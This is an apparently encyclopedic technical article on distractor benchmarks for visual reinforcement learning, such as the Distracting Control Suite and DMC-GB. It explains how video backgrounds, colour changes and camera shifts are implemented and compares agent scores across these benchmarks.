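# Distractor benchmarks for visual continuous control: video backgrounds, color changes and camera shifts

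## The control tasks, the agents and what counts as a distractor

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. In visual continuous control, the environment is usually a simulated robot, each action is a set of real numbers that drive its motors, and the agent sees only a camera image. Distractor benchmarks keep the physics of such a task but change the image by playing natural video behind the robot, changing colors or moving the camera. Researchers use them to test whether an agent that controls the robot well has learned to pick the robot out of the image or depends on the rest of the scene staying the same.

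### Six tasks and their scores

The best-known distractor benchmarks modify a standard set of tasks, the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The suite is built on the physics engine MuJoCo, and nearly all its tasks use the same reward scale. Six of the tasks appear more often than the others, and researchers first grouped them to test an agent called PlaNet.

| Task | What earns reward | Numbers per action | Action repeat |
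|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup catch | 1 per step while a ball on a string is in the cup, otherwise 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cartpole swingup | Swinging a hanging pole upright by pushing the cart at its base, then balancing it | 1 | 8 |
| Cheetah run | Forward speed of a two-legged runner, in proportion, up to 10 meters per second | 6 | 4 |
| Finger spin | Keeping a hinged body turning with a mechanical finger | 2 | 2 |
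| Reacher easy | 1 per step while the tip of a two-link arm is inside a randomly placed target | 2 | 4 |
| Walker walk | An upright torso, enough height and forward speed in a two-legged walker | 6 | 2 |

Reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the sum of rewards over one episode, runs from 0 to 1,000. In many tasks, a return of 1,000 is impossible because the robot needs time to get into a state that earns full reward. For example, a pole may have to swing up before it can balance. In some tasks, the return corresponds directly to behavior. A return of 960 on ball in cup catch means the ball was in the cup for 960 of the 1,000 steps. A return of 515 on cheetah run means an average speed of about 5 meters per second, half the speed that earns full reward.

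In learning from states, the simulator gives the agent the robot's joint positions and velocities directly. In the visual version, the agent receives three consecutive color frames of 84 by 84 pixels, stacked into one input so that it shows how fast the limbs move as well as where they are. Each action is a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The simulator applies it for several steps in a row (the action repeat in the table), so an episode of cheetah run contains only 250 decisions. Papers usually still count training time in simulator steps, and 500,000 steps make 500 episodes.

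### The agents

Many of the agents in these tests use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Training samples stored experiences and, for each one, moves the critic's estimate toward the target r + γV(s′). Here r is the reward the agent received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Training also shifts the actor toward actions with high estimated reward. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices, which keeps the agent exploring.

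The actor and critic share an encoder that turns the image into a short vector of features. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, found that performance improved when only the critic's errors adjusted this encoder. When the actor's updates adjusted it too, they also changed the critic that the actor was training against. Tassa and colleagues had chosen the same arrangement for a different algorithm. The encoder holds over 90 percent of the agent's parameters, and under this arrangement it learns from reward alone unless the designer adds another training signal. Reward gives so large a network little information to learn from. In Yarats and colleagues' comparison on walker walk, SAC reached a return of 33 from pixels and 974 from states.

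Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, pointed to overfitting. They trained SAC with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger encoders did worse. Small random shifts of the training images removed most of the difference between the encoders and raised scores overall.

Two methods use this remedy. One is RAD, from *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The simulator renders frames of 100 by 100 pixels, and RAD crops a random 84-by-84 patch from each training example. All three frames in a stack get the same crop, which preserves the apparent motion. When Laskin and colleagues tested the crop's two effects separately, the benefit came from shifting the image, and hiding its edges did little. Maps of the encoder's activity on walker walk are consistent with that result. Without augmentation,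 the activity concentrated on the forward knee, while with cropping it spread along the edges of the body.

DrQ (Kostrikov et al.) pads an 84-by-84 image with 4 pixels on each side and then crops a random 84-by-84 window, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in any direction. It also averages the critic's estimates over two shifted copies of each image. The target becomes r + γ(Q₁ + Q₂)/2, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the critic's values for two copies of the next image, and DrQ averages over copies of the current image in a similar way. With one copy instead of two, DrQ is the same as RAD except for the choice of shift and settings.

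Random crops and shifts count as weak augmentation, as opposed to strong augmentation such as blending in another photograph. Crops and shifts move the robot and its background together. An agent trained with them learns faster in its one training scene, but it never sees a different background.

The gain in the unaltered scene is large. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, trained each agent for 500,000 steps with five random seeds and obtained these returns without any distractors:

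| Task | SAC | SAC with RAD | SAC with DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup catch | 146 | 962 | 958 |
| Cartpole swingup | 384 | 843 | 859 |
| Cheetah run | 165 | 515 | 546 |
| Finger spin | 481 | 976 | 808 |
| Reacher easy | 188 | 962 | 968 |
| Walker walk | 228 | 762 | 711 |
| **Mean** | **265** | **836** | **808** |

They also tested QT-Opt, which has no actor and picks each action by searching over the critic's estimates. A single random crop raised its mean score from 372 to 820. The walker scores are imprecise, with standard errors above 170 for both cropping methods. Baseline scores also vary between research groups. Laskin and colleagues report RAD scores that average about 898 on the same six tasks at 500,000 steps, including 728 on cheetah run, where Stone and colleagues got 515. A drop under distraction is therefore most informative when the scores with and without distractors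 come from the same code.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from stored experience. The model compresses images into a compact state and predicts the next state and reward that follow from an action. Dreamer then trains an actor and a value estimate on imagined sequences of these states, without generating images. It acts in the simulator to collect new experience and repeats the cycle. Across 20 tasks of the suite, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps, while the best agent without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million. Researchers still test world models on the suite's tasks without distractors. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) uses 20 of them, with a budget of 1 million steps.

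Dreamer learns its compact state mainly through reconstruction, which trains the model to reproduce the whole image from its features. A later version of the agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), still gets most of its performance from reconstruction. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that because reconstruction covers every pixel, it does not train the model to discard distractors.

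### What counts as a distractor

A distractor is variation in the image that has no bearing on the task and that the agent cannot control. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, state this precisely, with a formalism that they credit to *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). Behind each image lies a hidden state z = (s, ξ). The part s holds what matters for the task, such as the pose of the robot, and ξ holds the rest. Two conditions define the split:

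- The parts evolve separately: p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ). The action a affects only s, and ξ follows its own course, as a video does.
- The reward R(s, a) depends on s and the action, and never on ξ.

The formalism also assumes that each image determines the hidden state behind it, so a perfect encoder exists that returns the same s whatever the background. An agent with that encoder could score as well with distractors as without them, so under these assumptions a lower return reflects a failure of learning and not a harder control problem. The earlier paper *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains a related proof that the best policy for the controllable part is also the best policy overall, even if the uncontrollable part adds its own reward.

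A distractor, in the sense above, must be both uncontrollable and irrelevant to reward. The target in reacher easy appears at a random place and the arm cannot move it, but it is not a distractor because all the reward depends on it. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts a world model's features by both controllability and relevance to reward.

The assumption about images can also fail when an object passes in front of the robot. The picture then no longer determines the robot's pose, so no encoder can recover the pose from that picture alone. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which separates controllable from uncontrollable features, acknowledges that this separation works for extraneous background pixels but not for occlusion of the task itself.

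*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) lists camera viewpoint, along with background, among the factors irrelevant to control. This fits the formal definition, because the camera's position changes neither the physics nor the reward. But moving the camera also changes the pixels that show the robot. An encoder can cope with a new background by ignoring part of the picture, whereas a new viewpoint requires it to recover the same pose from a different projection. These seem to be different skills, and a single score for "robustness to distractors" mixes them.

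Distractors can also produce images much like those from domain randomization, a technique for moving robots from simulation to the real world. In domain randomization, the engineer deliberately varies colors, textures and other properties of the simulator so that the agent learns to tolerate the variation. Stone and colleagues treat distractors as part of the problem to be solved, rather than as part of the solution like randomization. An agent cannot influence a distractor or generate more examples of it at will, and it must handle distractors during both training and evaluation.

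### Where the idea came from

The original suite has no distractors. The camera view, lighting and background stay constant, and every change in the image reflects a change in something relevant to the task. Stone and colleagues saw this as the reason success on the suite is a poor guide to learning on real robots.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, had made a broader form of the complaint, arguing that the usual test environments contain very little information. The source code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, and the core of MuJoCo about one megabyte. They saw natural video as an easy way to add real-world complexity, so they replaced the black background of Atari games with footage of driving cars, drawn from 840 videos, and trained standard agents. In some games the agents failed completely, while in others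 their performance fell only slightly. In the four games where they also tried random noise as a background, video hurt performance more than noise did.

Zhang and colleagues put the same footage in place of the floor in four MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym, which is separate from the DeepMind suite. The video made little difference in these tasks. When they replaced the entire image with random noise, two of the agents still learned policies as good as before. The agents had found movements that worked without any visual input, and Zhang and colleagues left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark. A small drop in performance under distraction is therefore not enough to show that an agent is robust, since the agent may not be using the image at all.

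Researchers added distractors to the DeepMind suite soon afterwards. Yarats and colleagues used a background of colored balls that bounced off one another and the edges of the frame, to imitate unrelated objects moving around a robotics laboratory. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) compared agents in settings with and without distractors. Each group chose its own distractors, which made results hard to compare, so Stone and colleagues designed the Distracting Control Suite as a common standard.

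### Two protocols

In a zero-shot test, researchers train an agent in the unaltered scene, then score it in altered ones without further training. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which accompanied *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), works this way, with one fixed training environment and test scenes that differ in color or background. Because the background never varies during training, the agent has no evidence that it is irrelevant. A low score shows that the agent depends on how the training scene looks, but not whether the same algorithm could have learned to ignore the background if trained on varied ones.

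In training under distraction, the perturbations are present both while the agent learns and when it is scored. This tests whether the algorithm can find the relevant part of the image while the rest keeps changing. A low score suggests difficulty with learning itself, at least within the training budget.

The second protocol can score agents on the videos used in training or on new ones. Stone and colleagues did both, using 30 new videos. Luo and colleagues criticize most earlier studies that train encoders to place similar situations close together for scoring agents only on unseen backgrounds. An agent can fail such a test because it never learned to filter out the training videos or because it learned to filter out only those videos, and the return alone does not distinguish the two causes.

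## How the benchmarks alter the image

Distractor benchmarks differ in how far the camera may move, which clips play behind the robot and whether the floor counts as part of the task. Some of these differences affect how a return should be interpreted, and a few exist between two versions of the same benchmark.

### The Distracting Control Suite

The suite changes the camera position, the object colors and the background. Stone and colleagues make these changes to the three-dimensional scene before the simulator draws it. The robot therefore always covers the part of the background video behind it and appears in the right perspective for each camera position.

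Each perturbation is a separate code wrapper around the task, and researchers can use one or any combination. Apple's *ml-core*, the code for a 2021 world-model agent called CoRe, includes a copy of the suite. That copy has a test to check that the camera code leaves the images unchanged at difficulty 0 in all six tasks.

Camera and color distractions each have their own difficulty magnitude β, from 0 to 1, which sets how far they can depart from the original scene and, in the dynamic version, how fast they change. Background difficulty is usually measured by the number of videos, from 0 to 60.

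A static perturbation stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. Stone and colleagues train for 500 episodes, so the agent sees 500 camera positions in the static setting. In the dynamic setting, the position changes with almost every image.

### The camera

Three angles and a distance describe the camera's pose. Azimuth is its position around the robot, elevation is its height above the horizontal, and roll is its tilt about its own line of sight. The limits are:

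- **Angles:** up to πβ/2 radians each, which is 90β degrees.
- **Distance:** between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the original distance.

At β = 1, the camera can move a quarter of the way around the robot, and its distance can range from half to two and a half times the original. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the robot can look anywhere from two-fifths of its usual height to twice its usual height. The camera stays in the upper half of the space around the robot, except in reacher easy, where the code removes this restriction.

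The code calculates the camera's remaining two angles, pitch and yaw, so that the camera points at the robot. In cheetah run and walker walk, the camera follows the robot's current position. In tasks with a fixed camera, such as cartpole swingup, it points at the robot's starting position, so the cart can slide away from the center of the image.

In the dynamic version, the camera's velocity follows a random walk. At each step n, the code adds random noise to the velocity v and then adds the velocity to the pose c:

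- vₙ = vₙ₋₁ + noise
- cₙ = cₙ₋₁ + vₙ

For movement through space, the noise has a standard deviation of β/10 and the velocity cannot exceed 2β/5. For roll, the figures are πβ/300 and πβ/50 radians per step. The code also keeps the pose within the limits above. The camera drifts smoothly because the noise affects its velocity instead of its position.

The camera's permitted roll range and maximum speed both grow in proportion to β, so at top speed it takes 50 steps to roll from one limit to the other at every difficulty.

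A moving camera gives the agent an unfamiliar picture. It also shifts the robot's pixels between the stacked frames, which makes the speed of the limbs harder to judge. Camera roll changes which direction in the image is up. With an 18-degree roll, an upright pole appears to lean by 18 degrees, and the agent has to find the true vertical from something else in the scene, such as the direction the cart slides.

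### Colors

Each color consists of a red, a green and a blue channel with values from 0 to 1. At the start of an episode, the suite draws each channel at random from within β of its original value. In the dynamic version, it then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03β to each channel at every step and keeps the channel within β of its original value.

Apple's copy of the code also keeps every channel between 0 and 1, a limit the paper's formula leaves out. With β = 0.2, a channel that starts at 0.9 can take values from 0.7 to 1, instead of up to 1.1. At β = 1, every channel can take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the original color.

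The colors drift slowly. At β = 0.2, the noise per step is 0.006. In cartpole swingup, which has the longest action repeat (8 steps), a color channel typically changes by about 0.017 between decisions, or 4 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Without the limits, the noise would add up to about 0.19 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, nearly the whole permitted distance. An agent that takes three successive frames as input therefore sees almost constant colors, although the colors can be quite different by the end of the episode.

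The code recolors every material in the scene, including the floor, but leaves the sky alone because it is a picture, not a material. It also recolors the target in reacher easy. The target's color is a distractor, unlike its position. At a high β, however, the target can end up nearly the same color as the arm or whatever is behind the target, so the agent may be unable to locate it.

### Video backgrounds

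The clips come from DAVIS 2017, a video dataset for research on separating objects from their surroundings. Stone and colleagues use its 60 training clips as backgrounds and hold back 30 more for tests on unseen video. Many of the clips put a moving person, animal or vehicle in the background.

A setting with b videos always uses the first b training clips in alphabetical order. With four videos, these are "bear", "bmx-bumps", "boat" and "boxing-fisheye". With eight, the suite adds "breakdance-flare", "bus", "car-turn" and "cat-girl". Every group that uses the standard settings therefore trains on the same few scenes.

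At the start of each episode, the suite picks a random clip and a random frame within it. The static version shows that frame for the whole episode, while the dynamic version plays the clip forwards or backwards from there, reversing at each end to avoid sudden cuts. The clips last a few seconds, so the video changes direction many times in one episode. The video advances one frame per simulator step, so an agent that acts every eight steps sees only every eighth frame.

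Smooth playback also depends on the order in which the frames load. The version of the code in Apple's *ml-core* loads them in whatever order the computer lists the files, without sorting them, so the background would jump around within the clip on a system that lists them out of sequence.

The suite projects the video onto the skybox, the distant surface that surrounds the scene. The floor hides part of the skybox in the original tasks, so Stone and colleagues make it fully transparent in reacher easy and set its opacity to 0.3 in ball in cup catch, cartpole swingup and finger spin. They leave it opaque in cheetah run and walker walk, where the floor is small and matters to the task. As a result, the same setting replaces more of the picture in some tasks than in others.

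In one experiment, Stone and colleagues blend the video with the original sky, with weights of β and 1 − β, instead of changing the number of clips. At β = 0.1, the clip is only faintly visible. They use this version for zero-shot tests, with all 60 clips. More clips make the task harder for an agent that trains with them, since it has more scenes to learn to ignore, but they don't make a single episode harder for an agent that has never seen any video.

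### The easy, medium and hard levels

The standard levels combine all three perturbations. Stone and colleagues define "easy" and "medium" levels, each in a static and a dynamic version. Agents train and are scored under these conditions. Stone and colleagues chose the perturbation strengths by experiment, so that the agents of the time could still learn something. The code from Google Research adds a "hard" level that is not in the paper. The last column of the table gives the strongest possible setting.

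| Setting | Formula | Easy | Medium | Hard | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β for camera and color | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Largest camera angle | 90β degrees | 9° | 18° | 27° | 90° |
| Distance, as a multiple of the original | 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β | 0.95–1.15 | 0.90–1.30 | 0.85–1.45 | 0.50–2.50 |
| Largest change per color channel | β | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Color noise per step | 0.03β | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
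| Top roll speed per step | 3.6β degrees | 0.36° | 0.72° | 1.08° | 3.6° |
| Background videos | | 4 | 8 | 60 | 60 |

In a medium-level episode of the dynamic version of cartpole swingup, for example, the suite first places the camera up to 18 degrees from its usual position in each direction and between 0.9 and 1.3 times as far from the cart as usual. It shifts each color channel by up to 0.2, or 51 levels out of 255. It then picks one of the eight clips, which appears in the sky and through the mostly transparent floor. From then on, the camera drifts, the colors change slowly and the video plays. The agent acts every eight steps, and the camera can roll up to 5.8 degrees in that time.

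The medium level leaves most of the relevant information in the picture, because moving the camera 18 degrees around the cart makes the cart's sideways movements look only about 5 percent shorter. At β = 0.5, the camera can move 45 degrees, which makes the movements look 29 percent shorter. At β = 1, the camera can point straight along the track, so that the cart moves directly towards or away from it. A low return at that strength could come from too little information in the image as well as from distraction. The formal assumption that each image determines the robot's state is therefore doubtful at the strongest camera settings.

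Stone and colleagues also include a "blind" test, which uses the medium settings but turns the camera around so that nothing relevant is in view. The blind score gives a lower bound for each task, so a return on the medium level is evidence of useful vision only if it is higher.

### The DMControl Generalization Benchmark

The zero-shot tests of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB) cover five tasks. Four are also in the Distracting Control Suite: ball in cup catch, cartpole swingup, finger spin and walker walk. The fifth, walker stand, only requires the same two-legged robot to stay upright. The tests do not include cheetah run or reacher easy.

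*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* defines four test settings:

- **color_easy** gives the background, the floor and the robot random colors.
- **color_hard** does the same with stronger changes.
- **video_easy** replaces the sky with natural video and keeps the floor.
- **video_hard** replaces the whole background, including the floor, with natural video.

Each setting changes either color or background, and none of them moves the camera. A low score is therefore easier to trace to one cause than one on the Distracting Control Suite's standard levels, which change all three at once. The paper also includes a task in which a simulated robot arm pushes a cube, with the camera, lighting and textures varied as well to come closer to real-world conditions.

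The benchmark has no counterpart to β. The paper shows example images but gives no numbers for the strength of the color changes, so readers can't tell from the paper alone which β would match color_hard. The code fixes the settings. geyang (2021) states that the download for *DMControl Generalization Benchmark*, an adapted copy of the code, includes all the test environments and their video files.

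The video_easy setting first appeared in tests of PAD, a method that keeps training the agent's encoder after deployment without using rewards. The video_hard setting uses part of RealEstate10K, a collection of footage filmed while moving through and around houses. The whole picture shifts as the camera moves, whereas many DAVIS clips center on one moving subject. An agent might learn to ignore one kind of motion and still have trouble with the other.

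### What disappears with the floor

*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) describes video_hard as a setting where video replaces the entire floor and background. Unlike video_easy, it therefore removes the ground under the robot and the shadows on it.

Agents use parts of the image that these benchmarks change. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* reports that agents tend to rely on features such as shadows, which can correlate with high reward during training but may be missing in the test. Relying on a shadow is more reasonable than relying on the color of the sky, because a shadow can indicate a robot's position or height.

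In walker walk, the floor may provide even more important information. The reward depends on forward speed, but the camera follows the robot, so the robot stays near the center of the image however fast it moves. The floor passing underneath shows the robot's speed directly. Once video replaces the floor, the agent has to work out the speed from the movement of the legs, while the background may move in an unrelated direction.

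The scores fit this explanation. SODA, the training method that the benchmark's paper introduces, loses about half of its return on walker walk between video_easy and video_hard, but only about a fifth on walker stand, where speed does not matter. These scores don't prove the explanation, because walking is harder than standing and any change to the image might reduce its return more. An experiment that removed the floor without adding video could separate the two effects.

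Stone and colleagues kept the floor in their walking tasks because they considered it relevant, while video_hard replaces it along with the rest of the background. The two benchmarks therefore differ in what counts as a distractor in walker walk. A low score on video_hard shows that an agent relies on the original surroundings, but some of what it relies on may be useful for the task.

### Variants

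Grigsby and Qi (2020) built *DMC Remastered*, a version of the control suite with seven visual factors that can each be switched on or off. Researchers can therefore test factors separately, including lighting, which neither of the two best-known benchmarks varies on its own. A description of a test on DMC Remastered is incomplete unless it states which factors were on.

Other researchers add video to the original tasks without using one of these benchmarks. They often use clips of people driving cars from Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human activities. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), which introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC), uses these clips in grayscale. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) uses Kinetics videos in full color.

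Whether the video is gray or in color could affect the difficulty considerably, because the robots in the control suite have colored bodies. An encoder can find the robot in front of gray video by detecting any color, but this shortcut fails when the video contains the same colors as the robot. The selection of clips also varies. One code release provides only 16 driving clips, all with names that begin with "A". The term "Kinetics backgrounds" therefore covers a range of tests that can differ in difficulty.

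Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2*, extend DMC-GB, adding cheetah run to the five earlier tasks and raising the number of test settings from four to twelve. Six of the settings are photometric, which means that they change colors and light but leave the robot in the same place in the image:

- color_easy and color_hard
- video_easy and video_hard
- color_video_easy and color_video_hard, which combine the two kinds of change

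The other six are geometric and move the robot's pixels:

- rotate_easy and rotate_hard
- shift_easy and shift_hard
- rotate_shift_easy and rotate_shift_hard

The geometric settings move the robot within the image, which the original benchmark never does. They are simpler than the camera changes in the Distracting Control Suite. A rotation or shift moves the robot's outline, while a camera that travels around the robot also changes the outline's shape and reveals hidden parts of the body. An agent could do well on all six geometric settings and still fail when it sees the robot from another side.

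The split also makes it easier to detect an agent that is robust to only one kind of change. For example, training on images with altered colors might prepare an agent for the photometric tests without helping it when the image is rotated. The separate averages for the two groups would show this difference, which a single average over all twelve settings would hide.

RL-ViGen (2023) covers a wider range of tasks, including tabletop manipulation, robot hands, driving, indoor navigation and locomotion tasks like those in the control suite. The paper argued that researchers had come to treat DMC-GB, which covers a narrow set of problems, as the standard test of visual generalization. In the locomotion tasks, RL-ViGen changes the robot's visual surroundings at several levels of difficulty. It fixes the action repeat at 2 for everything except tabletop manipulation. A cartpole agent with these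 settings would make four times as many decisions per episode as one with the usual repeat of 8, so even their scores in the unaltered scene would not be directly comparable.

DMC-VB, by Ortiz and colleagues, also starts from the control suite, but it is a dataset of recorded behavior, and agents learn from it without collecting new experience.

The table compares the benchmarks that use video and can be run as live tasks. It leaves out DMC Remastered and RL-ViGen, whose settings depend heavily on the chosen factors or tasks.

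| Benchmark | Video source | Perturbations | Protocol | Tasks | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite, standard levels | DAVIS 2017 | Camera, color and background together | Training under distraction | 6 | 4: easy and medium, each static and dynamic |
| Distracting Control Suite, version in the DMC-GB code | DAVIS 2017 | Camera, color and background together | Zero-shot | 5 | Strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 |
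| DMC-GB | PAD's clips (video_easy), RealEstate10K (video_hard) | Color or background | Zero-shot | 5 | 4 |
| DMC-GB2 | Same as DMC-GB | Color, background, rotation and shift, with some combinations | Zero-shot | 6 | 12 |
| Kinetics backgrounds | Kinetics, often driving clips | Background | Usually training under distraction | Varies | No fixed number |

### Different tests with the same name

The table lists the Distracting Control Suite twice because the DMC-GB code includes its own version. The original suite updates dynamic perturbations at every simulator step. Hansen and colleagues, who use the DMC-GB version, thought this made the test too hard for tasks with a large action repeat, such as cartpole, because more changes accumulate between decisions. Their version updates the perturbations every second step.

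The effect depends on the action repeat, which also differs between the two groups. Stone and colleagues use a repeat of 2 for walker walk, while Hansen and colleagues use 4. Dividing the action repeat by the number of steps between updates gives the number of times the perturbations change from one decision to the next:

| Task | Action repeat, original | Updates per decision, original | Action repeat, altered version | Updates per decision, altered version |
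|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker walk | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ball in cup catch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cartpole swingup | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The new schedule halves the number of perturbation updates in three of the tasks and leaves it the same in walker walk, where the longer action repeat offsets the change. Cartpole swingup still gets four times as many updates per decision as finger spin, so the imbalance that Hansen and colleagues wanted to correct remains. To make the tasks equal, the code would have to update the perturbations once per decision, whatever the action repeat.

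With the slower schedule, the camera in cartpole swingup at β = 0.2 can roll up to 2.9 degrees between decisions instead of 5.8, and the video advances four frames instead of eight. Successive images look more alike, which should make it easier for the agent to follow the pole. The limits on camera position and color stay the same, and static perturbations are unaffected.

Hansen and colleagues note that the changed update schedule applies equally to their own method and the ones they compare it with, so comparisons within their paper are fair. Their results are not directly comparable with those of Stone and colleagues, however, because the update schedule, training conditions and tasks all differ. Hansen and colleagues train in the unaltered scene, while agents on the standard easy and medium levels train with the perturbations present. An average over "the Distracting Control Suite" can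 include walker stand in one paper and cheetah run and reacher easy in another.

Almuzairee and colleagues include the Distracting Control Suite as an extra test in DMC-GB2 and state that they use the altered version from DMC-GB. Their results are therefore easier to compare with those of Hansen and colleagues than with results on the original suite.

Apple's copy keeps the original schedule of one video frame per simulator step but adds two levels, "hard_bg" and "pse", that change only the background. The "hard_bg" level uses all the training videos. The "pse" level trains the agent on two clips and tests it on all 30 held-back clips.

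Apple's code also scores agents with held-back clips on the ordinary levels. On "easy", an agent trains with the first four training clips and is scored with the first four held-back clips. Stone and colleagues describe the easy level only by its four videos and treat unseen videos as a separate experiment. An "easy" score from Apple's code therefore also tests generalization to new backgrounds, which the original easy score does not appear to do.

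The words "easy" and "hard" also have no common meaning across benchmarks. In the Distracting Control Suite, "easy" combines a moving or displaced camera, altered colors and one of four videos, and the agent has trained under those conditions. Video_easy changes only the sky, but the agent has never seen a changed sky before. General descriptions can be just as misleading. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, the main results for "video backgrounds" come from video_easy, and those for "random colors" come from color_hard. A reader who assumed that "video backgrounds" included video_hard would greatly overestimate the agents, because on walker walk, RAD scores 606 with video_easy and 56 with video_hard.

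## Tests on agents trained in the unaltered scene

The first zero-shot scores on these benchmarks date from 2020 and 2021. Stronger agents have since replaced the ones tested, but the scores are still worth examining closely because some of the tests changed only one part of the image at a time.

### Returns as each perturbation grows

Stone and colleagues took the SAC and QT-Opt agents they had trained without distractors and tested them separately on camera, color and background changes, raising the strength β from 0 to 1. For the background, they used the version that blends video into the original sky. The table gives the strength at which the best agents had lost half their return, averaged over the six tasks.

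| Perturbation | β at half the return | What that strength allows |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.6 | A shift of up to 153 levels out of 255 in each color channel |
| Camera | 0.2 | Angles of up to 18°, and 0.9 to 1.3 times the usual distance |
| Background | Below 0.1 | A sky that is less than 10 percent video |

β has a different meaning in each row, so the numbers alone don't show which change is largest. In terms of pixels, a blend at β = 0.1 moves any channel of the sky by at most 25 levels. Color changes up to six times that size, on the robot and the floor, did no more harm. The amount of change in the pixels therefore can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that recoloring leaves the outlines of objects in place, while even a faint video fills a nearly plain sky with edges and shapes that the encoder never met in training.

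The medium level's camera changes alone are enough to halve the return of an agent that has never trained with a displaced camera. This result is worse than it first looks, because 18 degrees is only the limit and the camera was closer to its usual place in many episodes.

The see-through floor, rather than the video, may account for part of the return lost in the background tests. The suite uses this floor in four of the six tasks, and Stone and colleagues do not state whether the agents had trained with it. If the agents had trained with the ordinary floor, even the faintest video came with a second change to the picture.

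Static perturbations lowered these agents' returns as much as dynamic ones did, so an unfamiliar image was enough to cause the loss, even without motion. A single still frame in the sky was as harmful as a moving video, and a camera fixed in the wrong place was as harmful as a drifting one.

The agents built on SAC tolerated color changes better than those built on QT-Opt, although both groups used the same encoder design and, with cropping, had scored about the same in the unaltered scene.

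### CURL, RAD and PAD on four settings

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* reports baseline scores on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark for CURL, RAD and PAD, all built on SAC with the same network and averaged over five runs. RAD trains on random crops. CURL does too, but it also trains the encoder to give similar features to two crops of the same image and different features to crops of other images. PAD keeps adapting during the test, so its higher scores are not evidence that its encoder was more robust when training ended. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) places PAD outside the zero-shot setting for the same reason.

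| Task | Method | color_easy | color_hard | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | CURL | 645 | 445 | 556 | 58 |
| | RAD | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| | PAD | 687 | 468 | 717 | 93 |
| Walker stand | CURL | 866 | 662 | 852 | 45 |
| | RAD | 807 | 644 | 745 | 231 |
| | PAD | 894 | 797 | 935 | 278 |
| Cartpole swingup | CURL | 668 | 454 | 404 | 114 |
| | RAD | 763 | 590 | 373 | 110 |
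| | PAD | 812 | 630 | 521 | 123 |

On walker walk, RAD scores 636 under mild color changes and 606 under video_easy, which puts a video in the sky. This difference is smaller than the spread between runs. Strong color changes reduce the score to 400. Under video_hard it falls to 56, less than a tenth of the video_easy score, and the five runs agree closely, with a standard deviation of 9.

Whether color changes or video backgrounds lower scores more depends on the task. In both walker tasks, all three methods score lower with color_hard than with video_easy. The order is reversed in cartpole swingup and finger spin. In finger spin, for example, RAD scores 667 under color_hard and 400 under video_easy.

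The video_easy scores are surprisingly high compared with the results of the blending experiment. With a fully opaque video in the sky, RAD averages 521 over the benchmark's five tasks, 70 percent of its color_easy average of 744. In the blending experiment, Stone and colleagues' best agents lost half their return before the video reached a tenth of full strength. The gap could arise because video_easy keeps the floor opaque, uses different clips, or was tested with an encoder that has 11 convolutional layers, compared with four in Stone and colleagues' agents. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so a claim that video backgrounds break agents trained in one scene should name the benchmark.

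### What the fall from 606 to 56 measures

Video_hard adds clutter, removes the floor and shadow, and uses different clips, so the drop in performance has several possible causes. Later papers describe the missing ground as part of the difficulty. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) reports that the performance of all its baseline methods drops sharply without the floor and the walker's shadow. *StarWM* (2026) adopts video_hard because, without a ground plane, an agent can't use a fixed texture as a spatial reference.

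*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* conjectures that the performance gap between the training scene and video_hard comes from observational overfitting. For example, an agent may rely on shadows that correlate with reward. The paper includes no test that removes only the shadow.

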